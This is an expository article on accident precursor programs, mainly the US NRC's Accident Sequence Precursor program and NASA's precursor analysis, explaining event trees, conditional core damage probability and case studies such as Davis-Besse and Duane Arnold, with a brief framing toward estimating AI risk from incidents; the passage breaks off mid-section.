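# Accident precursor programs and the updating of AI risk estimates from incidents

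## What an accident precursor is and why rare accidents call for them

An accident precursor is an event or condition that completes part of a path to a serious accident but stops short of it. For example, a nuclear plant loses outside power but its backup generators start, or a valve sticks open but an operator isolates it before the reactor core overheats. Engineers study precursors because each one may expose a fixable fault, and because together they are evidence about how often the full accident would happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, has run a precursor program since 1979, and organizations in aviation, spaceflight, chemicals and health care run related programs.

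All these fields share a difficulty. The accident that matters most happens so seldom that nobody can learn its frequency by counting.

### What a clean record can rule out

If accidents happen at random at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance that a machine runs for n years without one is e^(−λn). Here n measures exposure, the amount of operation in which an accident could have occurred. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would have made the observed record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so after n accident-free years the highest rate they would not reject is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper confidence limit, and only more accident-free years can lower it.

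Reactor safety analysts were in this position in the 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually cited as WASH-1400, counted some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) of commercial operation without a fuel-melting accident. The upper limit on the accident rate is then 3/200, or 0.015 per reactor-year, which is one meltdown every 67 reactor-years. At that rate, the roughly 100 plants the industry expected to have by 1980 would suffer three meltdowns every two years. The operating record alone could not rule this out, though hardly anyone thought the danger was so great. The risks, in the study's phrase, had to be "estimated, rather than measured".

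More operating experience lowers the limit only slowly. Reaching 5×10^-5 per reactor-year (one accident in 20,000 reactor-years) would take 60,000 reactor-years without an accident. That is 600 years for a fleet of 100, and the reactors at the end would have little in common with those at the start. Even after exactly one accident in n reactor-years, the usual 90% interval for the rate runs from about 0.05/n to 4.7/n, a roughly ninetyfold range. So few accidents also cannot show whether this year's plants are safer than last year's.

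### Paths, barriers and event trees

Analysts can get around this problem by breaking the accident into parts and estimating each one. For example, a hypothetical plant loses outside power 0.1 times a year on average, or once a decade. The loss of power is the initiating event, meaning the disturbance that starts a possible accident sequence. Two barriers, or safeguards that can stop the sequence, protect the reactor core from damage. Diesel generators should supply electricity, and they fail with probability 0.01 when needed. If they fail, a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity should keep the core cool until power returns, and it fails with probability 0.05. The end state is the accident whose probability the analyst wants to estimate, which here is core damage.

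An event tree is a diagram that follows the initiating event through the success or failure of each barrier. This one has three branches.

| What happens after the loss of outside power | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | Core safe |
| Generators fail, pump works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.00095 | Core safe |
| Generators fail, pump fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 | Core damage |

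The accident frequency is therefore 5×10^-5 a year. A real accident model, the full set of event trees and failure probabilities for a plant, has many initiating events and far more branches, but it uses the same kind of arithmetic.

Operating records can be used to estimate the separate factors even when accidents are too rare to estimate their product directly. A hundred such plants would lose outside power about ten times a year. Roughly once in ten years, the generators would also fail during one of these outages, and core damage would follow about once in 200 years. A decade of records would therefore include around a hundred trials of the generators, enough for a rough estimate of how often they fail, even with no accident. The pump would be needed only about once in that decade, so its failure rate has to come mostly from routine tests.

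Precursors go part of the way along these branches. A loss of power is a mild precursor if the generators work, and a severe one if they fail and only the pump prevents the end state. The conditional accident probability is the chance that the end state would have followed, given what happened. In the severe case it is 0.05. A precursor can also be a degraded condition, in which a safeguard is unavailable even though nothing calls on it. For example, if a mechanic finds on Friday that the pump could not have run since Monday, the plant was in a degraded condition for those days.

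A near miss is any event that could have caused harm but did not. It is a precursor only if it lies on a path to the accident in question. A worker who almost falls from a ladder at a nuclear plant has had a near miss, but one with no bearing on core damage. Analysts also have to limit which paths they count, because with enough imagination they can connect any event to a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* that if the NRC paired every event with a postulated rupture of the reactor vessel, which makes cooling impossible, every event would become a precursor.

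Multiplying the two failure probabilities assumes that the generators and the pump fail independently. Suppose instead that one generator failure in five comes from a flood that also disables the pump. The generators still fail one time in a hundred, but both machines now fail together on 0.002 + 0.008 × 0.05 = 0.0024 of demands, compared with 0.0005 under independence. The accident frequency rises to 2.4×10^-4 a year, almost five times the first answer. Precursors can help check the independence assumption. A committee of engineers and risk specialists argued in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) that if the two failures are linked, events involving both will occur more often than the model predicts.

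A precursor is still hard to interpret, because it is also an accident that did not happen. When the generators fail and the pump saves the core, one engineer may conclude that the plant came within a single failure of disaster, and another that the defenses worked. Both have a point, but a single success does little to distinguish a good pump from a bad one. A pump that fails one time in twenty would work 95 times in 100, and a pump that fails every other time would still work 50 times in 100. People nonetheless find repeated escapes reassuring. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA managers had come to regard strikes by loose insulating foam as normal because earlier flights had survived them.

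### From the Reactor Safety Study to Three Mile Island

Event trees came into reactor regulation with WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, started the study in the summer of 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study took three years, some 60 people and about four million dollars. The commission's staff had doubts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier attempts to calculate accident probabilities had given wildly inconsistent answers.

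The executive summary of the Rasmussen team's report put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion. It described non-nuclear events as about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The report drew fierce criticism, and in July 1977 the NRC set up a review group of seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis and chosen to span a wide range of opinion on nuclear safety.

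In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the Lewis Committee (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) judged event trees and fault trees to be sound methods. A fault tree traces the failure of a system back to the faults of its parts. The committee could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but it was sure that its margin of error was greatly understated. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inability to put numbers on common-cause failures, such as the flood in the example above. It added that nobody can draw a complete set of event trees, so there is always doubt about what such a calculation has left out. One member, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, doubting that analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by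 experience, which is the kind of limit that the 3/n rule gives.

If the trees are always incomplete, actual events are one of the few places to look for missing branches. The committee recommended that analysts subject significant accident sequences and precursors, as they occurred, to the same analysis as in the 1975 study, with peer review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces its program to this passage. Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC had not acted on one of the better insights of Rasmussen's team, that small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human error contributed a good deal to the risk. They said that neither the agency's research nor its regulation gave these causes matching attention.

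An event with all of these elements had already happened. On September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a spurious signal closed a valve that fed water to one of the steam generators. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure, lifted nine times and then stuck open, leaking coolant. The operators misread their instruments for a while, then worked out what was happening and stopped the sequence before it harmed the core.

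In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the signals, and part of the core melted.

Davis-Besse's management probably did report its event outside the plant, since the NRC's list of precursors carries it under a licensee event report number, and plants file those reports with the regulator. The National Academy of Engineering committee, drawing on an earlier history, wrote that management had documented the event and learned from it but had shared nothing with anyone outside the plant. More likely, the information was filed and went no further. A similar failure occurred in aviation. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and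 narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning TWA's. That discovery led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential national program that NASA runs.

NRC analysts later gave the Davis-Besse relief valve event a conditional core damage probability of 10^-3, a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would have ended in core damage. That is high enough for the agency's top category, "significant" precursors. But the NRC lists eight events from 1977 in that category, three of them at Davis-Besse, and four of the eight have higher scores. An official who reviewed the year's events from the highest score down would have reached this one late, so a precursor program might not have caught it in time. The event was valuable as a warning because of its mechanism, especially how the instruments misled the operators, and a reader had to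 understand the event to see that.

In the summer of 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC started the Accident Sequence Precursor program on the Lewis Committee's advice. A special inquiry into the accident, which reported in January 1980, reached a similar conclusion: the utilities and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically across the industry. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, credits the NRC's Division of Risk Analysis with founding the program, as does SAI, the contractor that did much of the early work, but the NRC's own 2024 description names a different office. The program's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), covered 1969 to 1979. According to Sattison, the reviewers went through about 19,400 event reports and kept 169 (under 1%) as precursors.

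### How wide the definition should be

By 2003 many industries had programs like this one, but there was little agreement on what they should include. That February the National Academy of Engineering, which advises the US government, began a seven-month study under a committee of safety and risk specialists. It held a workshop in Washington in July with people from aviation, aerospace, chemicals, health care and nuclear power, and published the papers and its conclusions as *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*.

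The committee chose to define precursors broadly, as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. The NRC's definition is much narrower. Its analysts count an event only if the calculated chance of core damage reaches a threshold, usually one in a million, so they need an accident model to calculate it.

With a high threshold or a very exact definition, staff may not report dangerous events, especially ones nobody foresaw. With a low threshold, reports arrive faster than anyone can read them, and the people who file them begin to doubt that reporting is worthwhile. The Aviation Safety Reporting System was receiving about 2,900 reports a month at the time, and its staff had the resources to log only 15 to 20 percent of them. The National Academy of Engineering committee did not favor either approach, but it observed that a precise definition may be impossible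 for new or immature technologies and for systems that lack a quantitative risk analysis.

Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, gives the better evidence against narrow definitions. Air traffic controllers did not report a near miss over La Guardia Airport because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error, so the rule had "defined away" the danger. Federal aviation officials had a computer system that logged every breach of specified separation distances, but it mostly turned up hazards they already knew about. By contrast, pilots writing in their own words to the Aviation Safety Reporting System revealed that skilled crews had almost lost control in the wake of Boeing 757s while following at the approved distance. Although broad reporting caught this hazard, the information did not reach the right decision makers until several accidents had occurred.

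For estimating a frequency, though, narrow definitions and automatic detection are much better. Tamuz notes that the number of voluntary reports changes with the incentives to report, so a rise may mean nothing about safety. Bagian, who ran the patient safety center of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, says more bluntly in *The Opportunity of Precursors* (2004) that rates from self-reported events measure what people chose to report. After his department defined which acts could lead to punishment and protected everything else, reports rose thirtyfold, and nobody would take this to mean that its hospitals had become thirty times more dangerous. Yet he would not have given up the reports. One described a patient pinned to a magnetic resonance scanner by "sandbags" that contained magnetic metal. The database had no earlier case, but when his staff visited hospitals they found that similar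 problems were common.

The right threshold depends on the purpose. A program that looks for unknown hazards should accept almost anything, while an estimate of accident frequency needs a fixed definition, a known exposure and some confidence that few qualifying events go missing. The nuclear program has come closest to meeting both needs, because the law requires plants to report and because its reviewers may keep any event they judge could have led to core damage, even one that fits no other criterion. The committee wanted every strict system to leave room for this kind of judgment. In the two-barrier plant, for example, a reporting rule based on the event tree would collect power losses, generator failures and pump failures but miss water on the floor of the room that houses both machines.

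The committee made eleven recommendations, most of them about management. It advised organizations to define the events they want reported in terms that everyone expected to report can understand. Staff at chemical plants had noticed events that would have interested their managers but did not report them because the events did not match the stated definition. The committee also advised organizations to use a hazard analysis to decide which events matter, link reports back to that analysis to set priorities, and make honest reporting safe for the person who reports. It recommended that companies in hazardous industries keep formal programs and share what they learn with competitors, and that government agencies without a policy on precursors write one.

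As evidence for this advice, the committee could point to changes in pilot training, procedures and equipment that followed from airline programs, but it knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit analysis of any precursor program. It wrote that it "firmly believes" such programs often pay for themselves, and it called for research to measure how much they reduce risk.

The same question now arises for AI. The accidents that most worry developers and regulators have few or no recorded cases, there is no agreed event tree for them, and the technology is as immature as any the committee had in mind. AI systems do produce incidents, near misses and test results, and it matters whether these can be used to estimate risk or only to identify things to fix.

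## How the US nuclear program gives an event a probability

Each American nuclear plant has its own accident model, and AI still has no equivalent. Analysts in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program score an event by changing the plant's model to match what happened and recalculating the chance of core damage. The result is usually a single number, so the agency can compare a storm in Iowa with a faulty valve in Texas.

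The Iowa storm, a derecho (a fast-moving line of severe thunderstorms), struck the Duane Arnold plant on August 10, 2020, while the reactor was running at 82% power. According to the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021), the winds disturbed the electric grid, both emergency diesel generators started automatically, and the plant lost its outside power. The emergency systems kept working and the core was not damaged. The analysis nonetheless gave the storm a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 8×10^-4, or one chance in 1,250.

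### From a plant's report to a list of candidates

Federal regulations require plants to file a licensee event report after certain kinds of failure or shutdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains what happens next in a program description that it revised in July 2024. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, reads the reports and passes one on for analysis if it describes at least one of the following:

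- a reactor trip (a sudden shutdown) with a complication, such as control rods that failed to insert or safety equipment that was out for maintenance;
- a trip involving one of a list of dangerous faults, such as a loss of outside power, a coolant leak or a ruptured steam generator tube;
- a failure that left even one train of a major safety system unable to do its job (a train is one of the duplicate sets of equipment in a system);
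- an event that the plant's owner has itself scored at one in a million or more;
- anything else that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage.

The loss of outside power at Duane Arnold is on the list of dangerous faults. Most reports meet none of the criteria, and the contractor sets aside about 85% of them.

The NRC has changed these criteria several times since writing them in 1988. For events of the 1970s and 1980s, reviewers typically dropped a failure if the duplicate equipment still worked. Analysts later learned that one failed train can by itself exceed the threshold of one in a million, so the agency thinks its precursor counts for those decades are probably too low. Staff revised the criteria in 2018, partly to avoid dropping such failures too early. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019), they also raised the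 threshold for events that owners had scored themselves from 10^-8 to 10^-6.

An analyst first looks for a simple reason to reject a candidate event. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) has several examples. At the Dresden plant in Illinois, workers found air in the discharge pipe of an emergency cooling system, but engineers later concluded that the system would still have worked. At Hatch in Georgia, a failed electronic card shut off the same kind of system for about four hours, far less than the 14 days the plant's operating rules allow. The analyst can also run a quick calculation with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If the event still falls below the threshold, it does not need a detailed analysis.

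For many degraded conditions, the analyst can use a rating from the NRC's inspectors, who assign colors to lapses by plant operators. Green means the lapse added less than 10^-6 to the probability of core damage, white means 10^-6 to 10^-5, yellow means 10^-5 to 10^-4, and red means 10^-4 or more. When the precursor program adopts a rating, the color becomes the program's official result. This saves work but loses precision, because two white events can differ in risk by almost a factor of ten.

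Analysts cannot use the inspectors' rating if the reactor tripped, if the inspectors left out other equipment that was out of service at the time, or if nobody at the plant was at fault. After a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, inspectors made a preliminary finding above green. The NRC later decided that it could not attribute the failure to any deficiency in the operator's performance, which left no inspection score. The precursor analysts then calculated 1×10^-5 for one of the plant's reactors and 5×10^-6 for the other. Both counted as precursors, because a failed generator is unavailable whether or not anyone is at fault. Duane Arnold also needed its own analysis, because the reactor had tripped and inspectors had found no violations.

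### Two ways to calculate the score

If an initiating event occurred, the analyst calculates the CCDP:

CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the failures that occurred)

Analysts set the initiating event's frequency in the model to 1 because, as the NRC put it in a follow-up study of the Duane Arnold storm, "the event happened". They also set the failure probability of equipment that failed to 1. Equipment that worked or wasn't needed keeps its usual failure probability, so a generator that ran is still given some chance of failing. Analysts are estimating how often the same initiating event and equipment failures would lead to core damage. If they treated the equipment that worked as certain to work, every score would be zero, because none of these events ended in core damage.

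In the hypothetical plant with two barriers, a loss of outside power with nothing else wrong has a CCDP of 0.01 × 0.05, or 5×10^-4, the chance that both the generators and the pump fail. If the pump is under repair that day, the CCDP rises to 0.01.

A loss of power can therefore score highly even when every safeguard works, as happened at Duane Arnold. In slides for the *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, NRC staff noted that the storm's risk significance was high compared with other events, although the emergency systems had remained functional.

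The CCDP does not depend on how rare the initiating event is. An analyst multiplies it by the frequency of such storms to find how much they add to a plant's yearly risk. If a storm this bad struck once a century, a CCDP of 8×10^-4 would add 8×10^-6 a year. In the follow-up study, NRC staff used the normal frequency of weather-related power losses to calculate the change in risk at plants that might be similarly exposed, such as single-reactor sites without a dedicated alternative source of power.

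If equipment was unavailable but no initiating event occurred, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP). It is roughly the increase in accident frequency multiplied by the time that the increase lasted:

ΔCDP ≈ (λ_degraded − λ_baseline) × T

The increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) is the increase in the plant's core damage frequency, λ, multiplied by the duration of the degraded condition, T. Suppose a fault raises the frequency from 1×10^-5 to 3×10^-5 a year for 94 days. The ΔCDP is 2×10^-5 × 94/365, or about 5×10^-6. If workers had repaired the fault within 18 days, the ΔCDP would have stayed below one in a million.

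In the two-barrier plant, the pump fault that the mechanic found on Friday had lasted four days. Without the pump, core damage follows whenever the plant loses outside power and the generators fail, which is expected 0.001 times a year. The baseline frequency of core damage is 0.00005 a year, so the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the four days is 0.00095 × 4/365, or about 1×10^-5.

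The duration is counted from when the equipment became unable to work, which may be long before anyone noticed. If a generator fails its monthly test because of a fault that dates from just after the last successful one, it has been unavailable for a month. A fault that goes unnoticed for long enough can therefore score as high as a more dramatic one. The degraded conditions among the 2024 precursors lasted from 92 days to a year. Of the 90 degraded conditions that the program counted as precursors in 2009–2018, 26% had existed for at least ten years.

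When a reactor trips while some of its equipment is degraded, analysts should calculate both measures, and the program keeps the higher value. The same thresholds generally apply to both.

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Category |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 or more | Precursor |
| 10^-4 or more | Important precursor |
| 10^-3 or more | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The exception is the lowest threshold for initiating events, which varies by plant. Reactors sometimes trip for ordinary reasons, and the NRC does not want to analyze every uncomplicated shutdown. For each plant, it therefore calculates the CCDP of a trip in which the plant permanently loses its main feedwater (the water that normally carries away the reactor's heat) and of one in which it permanently loses its condenser (which turns used steam back into water). The plant's threshold is the larger of the two results, or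 10^-6 if both are lower.

The exception excluded a fairly serious event at Waterford in Louisiana. On March 21, 2024, a transformer there failed and caught fire, the reactor tripped, and one set of safety equipment had to run on its emergency generator. A fault in the feedwater controls forced operators to take over by hand. The analyst's CCDP was 6×10^-6, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8×10^-5, so the event was not a precursor, although a degraded condition there with the same CCDP would have been. Four months later, a loss of outside power at South Texas, where the threshold is evidently lower, became a precursor with a CCDP of only 4×10^-6. The NRC's count therefore leaves out some events with a CCDP above one in a million.

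### Changing the model to match the event

The NRC's accident models are called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. Each represents one plant with event trees and fault trees, which software combines to calculate the expected frequency of core damage. Before the first SPAR models appeared in 1992, analysts used simpler calculations. The agency thinks these were probably good enough most of the time but may have overestimated the risk of some events.

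In a detailed analysis, the analyst first works out what happened at the plant and compares it with the model. If the model lacks something that mattered, such as a shared cause that could disable two machines or another way of cooling the core, the analyst adds it. The analysis therefore also tests the model, and the additions improve it for the NRC's other work.

The analyst first runs the model assuming the crew repairs nothing, then considers what the crew could have done. Credit for these possible actions, called recovery credit, can lower a score considerably. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates its rules with a plant that trips while one train of its backup feedwater system is unavailable. The owner may argue that operators could have used a separate standby system. The NRC gives credit only if the standby system and a procedure for using it existed at the time, operators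 were trained to use it, and earlier analyses indicate that they would have had enough time. The owner must also consider whether using the standby system would have distracted the crew from repairing the original equipment.

At Duane Arnold, the most important credit was for FLEX, the portable pumps and generators that American plants bought after the 2011 Fukushima accident. *Fukushima 10 years later*, from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman on the NRC's final analysis. According to Lyman, the mean risk of core damage was one in 1,250, but it would have been nearly one in 100 without credit for FLEX. The NRC also told an audience that FLEX had shown a significant safety benefit in this type of event.

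The program calls for sensitivity analyses like this one, in which analysts change an uncertain assumption and rerun the model. Here the assumption about FLEX changed the result roughly tenfold. With FLEX, the storm was an important precursor, just under the threshold for a significant one. Without it, the storm would have been well over that threshold. It is reasonable to credit equipment that was at the plant, but crews have hardly ever needed FLEX in a real emergency, so its failure probability rests on much thinner evidence than that of a diesel generator. The 8×10^-4 is best read as the NRC's central estimate, with considerable uncertainty.

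A second analyst and the branch chief then review every candidate, including the rejected ones, and division managers also review each event that exceeds the threshold. Since 2024 the NRC has sent every preliminary precursor analysis to the plant's owner for 30 days of comment. Before then it did so only for scores of 10^-4 or more, which included Duane Arnold's. Owners have access to the SPAR models of their own plants and can repeat the calculation. They can dispute the facts or the assumptions, but the NRC generally wants documents to support any change.

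The NRC finished the Duane Arnold analysis on March 4, 2021, almost seven months after the storm. The agency also has a faster procedure, in which staff estimate an event's risk within several days to decide how closely to inspect the plant. An NRC employee formally objected to how the procedure was applied to Duane Arnold, and Beyond Nuclear says the agency had declined to look harder at the storm until then. The dissent may well have sped up the follow-up study, but the precursor program would probably have scored the storm anyway, since a reactor trip with a loss of outside power meets its criteria.

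### Overlapping failures and the Davis-Besse vessel head

Two faults that happen at the same time can be far more dangerous than the same faults a month apart. NRC analysts call such overlaps windowed events. Suppose the two-barrier plant's generators are broken for 30 days and the pump is also broken for four of them. Taken separately, the generator fault has a ΔCDP of about 4×10^-4 and the pump fault about 1×10^-5. Their sum is little more than 4×10^-4, but it leaves out the extra risk from the four days when both are broken.

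But during the four days in which both are out, any loss of outside power leads to core damage, so the accident frequency is 0.1 a year. Those days contribute 0.1 × 4/365, or about 1.1×10^-3. The other 26 days add about 3.5×10^-4, for a total of 1.4×10^-3. The overlap more than triples the score and turns an important precursor into a significant one, which an analyst who scored each fault separately would have missed.

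To find overlaps, analysts search the plant's other reports, going back no more than a year. They miss some, partly because plants do not usually have to report the failure of a single train if the system has others, so the second fault may not be in any event report. Inspection reports and conversations with inspectors fill some of these gaps. Analysts also do not reopen a finished analysis when a later report reveals an overlap. They look for the overlap when they score the later report, if it passes the first screening.

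Planned maintenance needs different treatment, because the model already accounts for machines sometimes being out of service. In one NRC example, a diesel generator was broken for three months, and the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for 15 hours of that time. The model gives each generator a 1.48% chance of being in maintenance, which comes to about 32 hours in three months. This already covers the 15 hours, so counting them again would inflate the score.

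In another example, the broken generator was out for 15 days and the other was in maintenance for seven of those days. The model would predict only about five hours of maintenance in 15 days. (The NRC's document gives 2.49 hours because its calculation mistakenly uses seven days.) Here the analyst has to score the eight days with one generator out and the seven days with both out separately, then add the results.

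The last event to reach 10^-3 was a combination of this kind at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. In early 2002, workers found cracks in the nozzles where the control rod mechanisms enter the reactor vessel's head, its heavy steel lid. Coolant had leaked through the cracks, and its boric acid had corroded the head. The head had not ruptured, so the score measures a degraded condition rather than an initiating event.

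If the head had given way, the reactor would have lost coolant and the emergency pumps would have had to replace it. The pumps first draw on a storage tank. When that is empty, they recirculate the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the containment building. At Davis-Besse, debris could have plugged the screen over the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating the water. The plant's staff discovered these conditions on different dates, but the NRC's analysts scored them together. The corrosion made a large leak more likely, and the other faults made it more likely that a leak would end in core damage, so the effects multiply, as they do with the generators and the pump.

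The result was 6×10^-3, or about one chance in 170. No later event through 2024 had reached a sixth of that. The NRC's list of significant precursors has more than 50 entries going back to 1969, but only four date from after 1990. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama tops the list with a score of 0.4. An engineer started it while using a candle to check for air leaks.

### What the program finds in a year and in a decade

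In 2024 plants filed 165 event reports. The first screening removed 141, leaving 24 for analysis. These yielded nine precursors, two of them from a single report of a generator fault that affected both reactors at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a failed generator at Waterford, for which the plant had filed no event report. Eight of the ten precursors rest on inspection findings, and most of these are scored only by the color white. The two with numerical scores, both at South Texas, scored 4×10^-6 and, in a preliminary analysis, 3×10^-6.

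From 2015 to 2024 the program identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any decade of its history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk from precursors. Only these two scored 10^-4 or higher, so Duane Arnold must be one of them. An assumption about portable pumps at one plant can therefore affect the decade's total risk more than dozens of small events do.

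The number of precursors in a year is thus a poor guide to that year's risk. The NRC found two precursors in 2019, a record low, and seven in 2020, when one storm mattered more than the other six precursors combined. Analysts can add up the scores instead, but that raises other difficulties.

The NRC found no rising trend in precursors from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that its oversight remained effective. The lack of a trend is weak evidence, because a program that finds seven or eight precursors a year cannot reliably detect a moderate change. For example, diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in 2022–2024, tying the program's highest three-year total, yet the test for a trend over the decade was not significant. The agency also cautions that precursor data should be only one input to a judgment about the industry's safety. It published its latest yearly results in the *Accident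 Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* on June 16, 2026.

The longer record gives stronger evidence of a decline. The rate of precursors has fallen significantly since 1969, even though early screening probably missed many, and important precursors have become much rarer. Simplified calculations may explain a few of the high early scores, but probably not a fall of this size.

### What the accident models leave out

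A SPAR model can calculate risk only from the hazards it includes. For most of the program's history, the models concentrated on faults that begin inside the plant, such as equipment failures and pipe breaks. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all of them in December 2017. The score of every degraded condition has included earthquake risk since 2018 and the risk from high winds, including tornadoes and hurricanes, since 2020. Most models still lacked fires and floods inside the plant when the agency revised its program description in 2024.

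The gap matters most for degraded conditions. If an earthquake or a storm cuts a plant's power, the analyst knows this and can score what followed. But the score for a degraded condition depends on everything that might have happened while the equipment was out, so an analyst whose model has no earthquakes is in effect assuming that the plant could not have had one.

Suppose, for example, that the two-barrier plant has a fire once in a thousand years that cuts off outside power and also destroys the generators. Only the pump then protects the core. If the pump is broken, each such fire leads to core damage, so the accident frequency during the pump's outage rises by a further 0.00095 a year over the baseline. The four-day pump fault now scores 2×10^-5, twice as much as before. A fire that would destroy even a working pump adds nothing to the score, because the outcome is the same whether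 or not the pump was already broken.

When the SPAR model lacks a hazard, the analyst consults other sources, such as fire studies the owner submitted with a request to change its license. Some of these studies date from the mid-1990s. The analyst looks for likely fires that would disable the other machines able to do the missing machine's job. The NRC expects only a judgment on whether the hazard would push the event over the threshold, not an exact number. A score from before 2018 may therefore be lower than the same fault would receive today, and some old faults that fell just under the threshold might now count as precursors.

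Some omissions come from the program's scope rather than its models. Idaho National Laboratory does not review security-related reports and the program does not evaluate them, so its scores provide little information about sabotage. The program also covers only American plants.

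## How NASA and aviation judge precursors without a full accident model

The NRC's analysts can quantify the risk from a broken generator because they have a model of the plant around it. Most hazardous industries, like AI, lack a model that complete. NASA and the aviation authorities instead rank events using experts' judgments of how bad the accident could have been and how much protection against it remained.

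NASA had an accident model for the space shuttle, but engineers could not count on it to reveal new dangers. Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues (2010), in *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, explain that such models often draw on historical or generic failure statistics. Anomalies, or departures from how a system should behave, show which faults the real system has. When the anomalies do not match the model, NASA has probably underestimated a risk.

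### From an anomaly to a grade

Both shuttle losses, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, were caused by mechanisms that had appeared on earlier flights. In its *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook*, NASA (2011) acknowledges that its procedures had not shown how much risk those anomalies carried. Its safety advisory panel had complained that "no process addresses the need to update a hazard analysis when anomalies occur". In February 2007 the agency convened a working group, which started from the NRC's program and had a first version of a method by 2008. NASA published the handbook in December 2011.

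Each NASA program chooses its own end state, which NASA says is usually the loss of the crew, the vehicle, the mission or its scientific results. Analysts then collect anomalies and screen out the unimportant ones. They identify the physical cause of each remaining anomaly, imagine worse versions of the same fault, gather evidence and assign a grade.

NASA tried the method on the shuttle in three working sessions at the Johnson Space Center between November 2007 and April 2009. The teams worked through more than 150 anomalies, according to Maggio, Groen and colleagues in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*. Each team had a facilitator, engineers who knew the equipment and risk analysts who knew what its failure would do to the vehicle. The people who had sorted the anomalies during the flights joined the teams for the second session.

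The teams developed their screening rules as they worked. The first session covered the small engines that steered the shuttle in orbit, which had to keep working after any two failures. The team decided to drop a failure that this spare capacity could absorb, provided that its cause could not disable several machines at once and the failure could not spread to equipment upstream or downstream or damage nearby hardware. A leak of hydrazine, the engines' fuel, would not be dropped even if the engines had fuel to spare, because it could damage nearby hardware.

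NRC reviewers used a similar rule for short losses of a duplicate machine, and the NRC later concluded that its early screening had dropped too much. NASA's three conditions guard against some of that error. In the second session, the team also tightened the wording so that a failure qualified only if working spares were present. It added a rule that analysts could ignore a faulty instrument if its readings were not used for real-time decisions, automatic control, warnings or managing backups.

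By the third session, the rules were screening out 70% of the anomalies, which helped the team get through about twice as many as in the first. Screening can also hide problems. Leveson and Katz (2004), in *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, criticized some organizations for labeling an anomaly "in family" once somebody had accepted or waived it, even if the behavior violated the system's requirements and nobody had found its cause. NASA's rules are safer because they depend on what a fault could do, not on whether it was accepted before.

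The next step, generalization, has no real counterpart in nuclear scoring, where NRC analysts keep the failures that occurred and calculate what might have followed. NASA's teams also ask whether the same mechanism could operate in another place or with greater severity. In a hypothetical case, a worn seal lets a little fuel escape from one engine. The same wear might affect seals in a tank, open a much larger leak, or cause the leak at a moment when the crew could not respond. An anomaly that flight staff had dismissed could still be a precursor, since some had been harmless only because of low intensity or lucky timing.

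Maggio and colleagues write that generalizing from an anomaly without knowing its mechanism would be almost entirely speculative. Some shuttle anomalies had no report on their cause, so the teams could not generalize from them. Waiting for the cause is also risky, since the fault may recur before the investigators finish.

### Two questions and a rule about evidence

The team next defines a "failure condition of concern", which is a specific state bad enough to worry the engineers, such as a pressure loss of more than 2 pounds per square inch per minute. It then rates two likelihoods on qualitative scales:

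- the Failure Condition Index, for how likely the mechanism is to produce that state;
- the Conditional Consequence Index, for how likely that state is to end in a severe accident.

Together they give a Potential Problem Index for the anomaly. The logic is that of an event tree with two branches:

P(accident | mechanism) ≈ P(failure condition | mechanism) × P(accident | failure condition)

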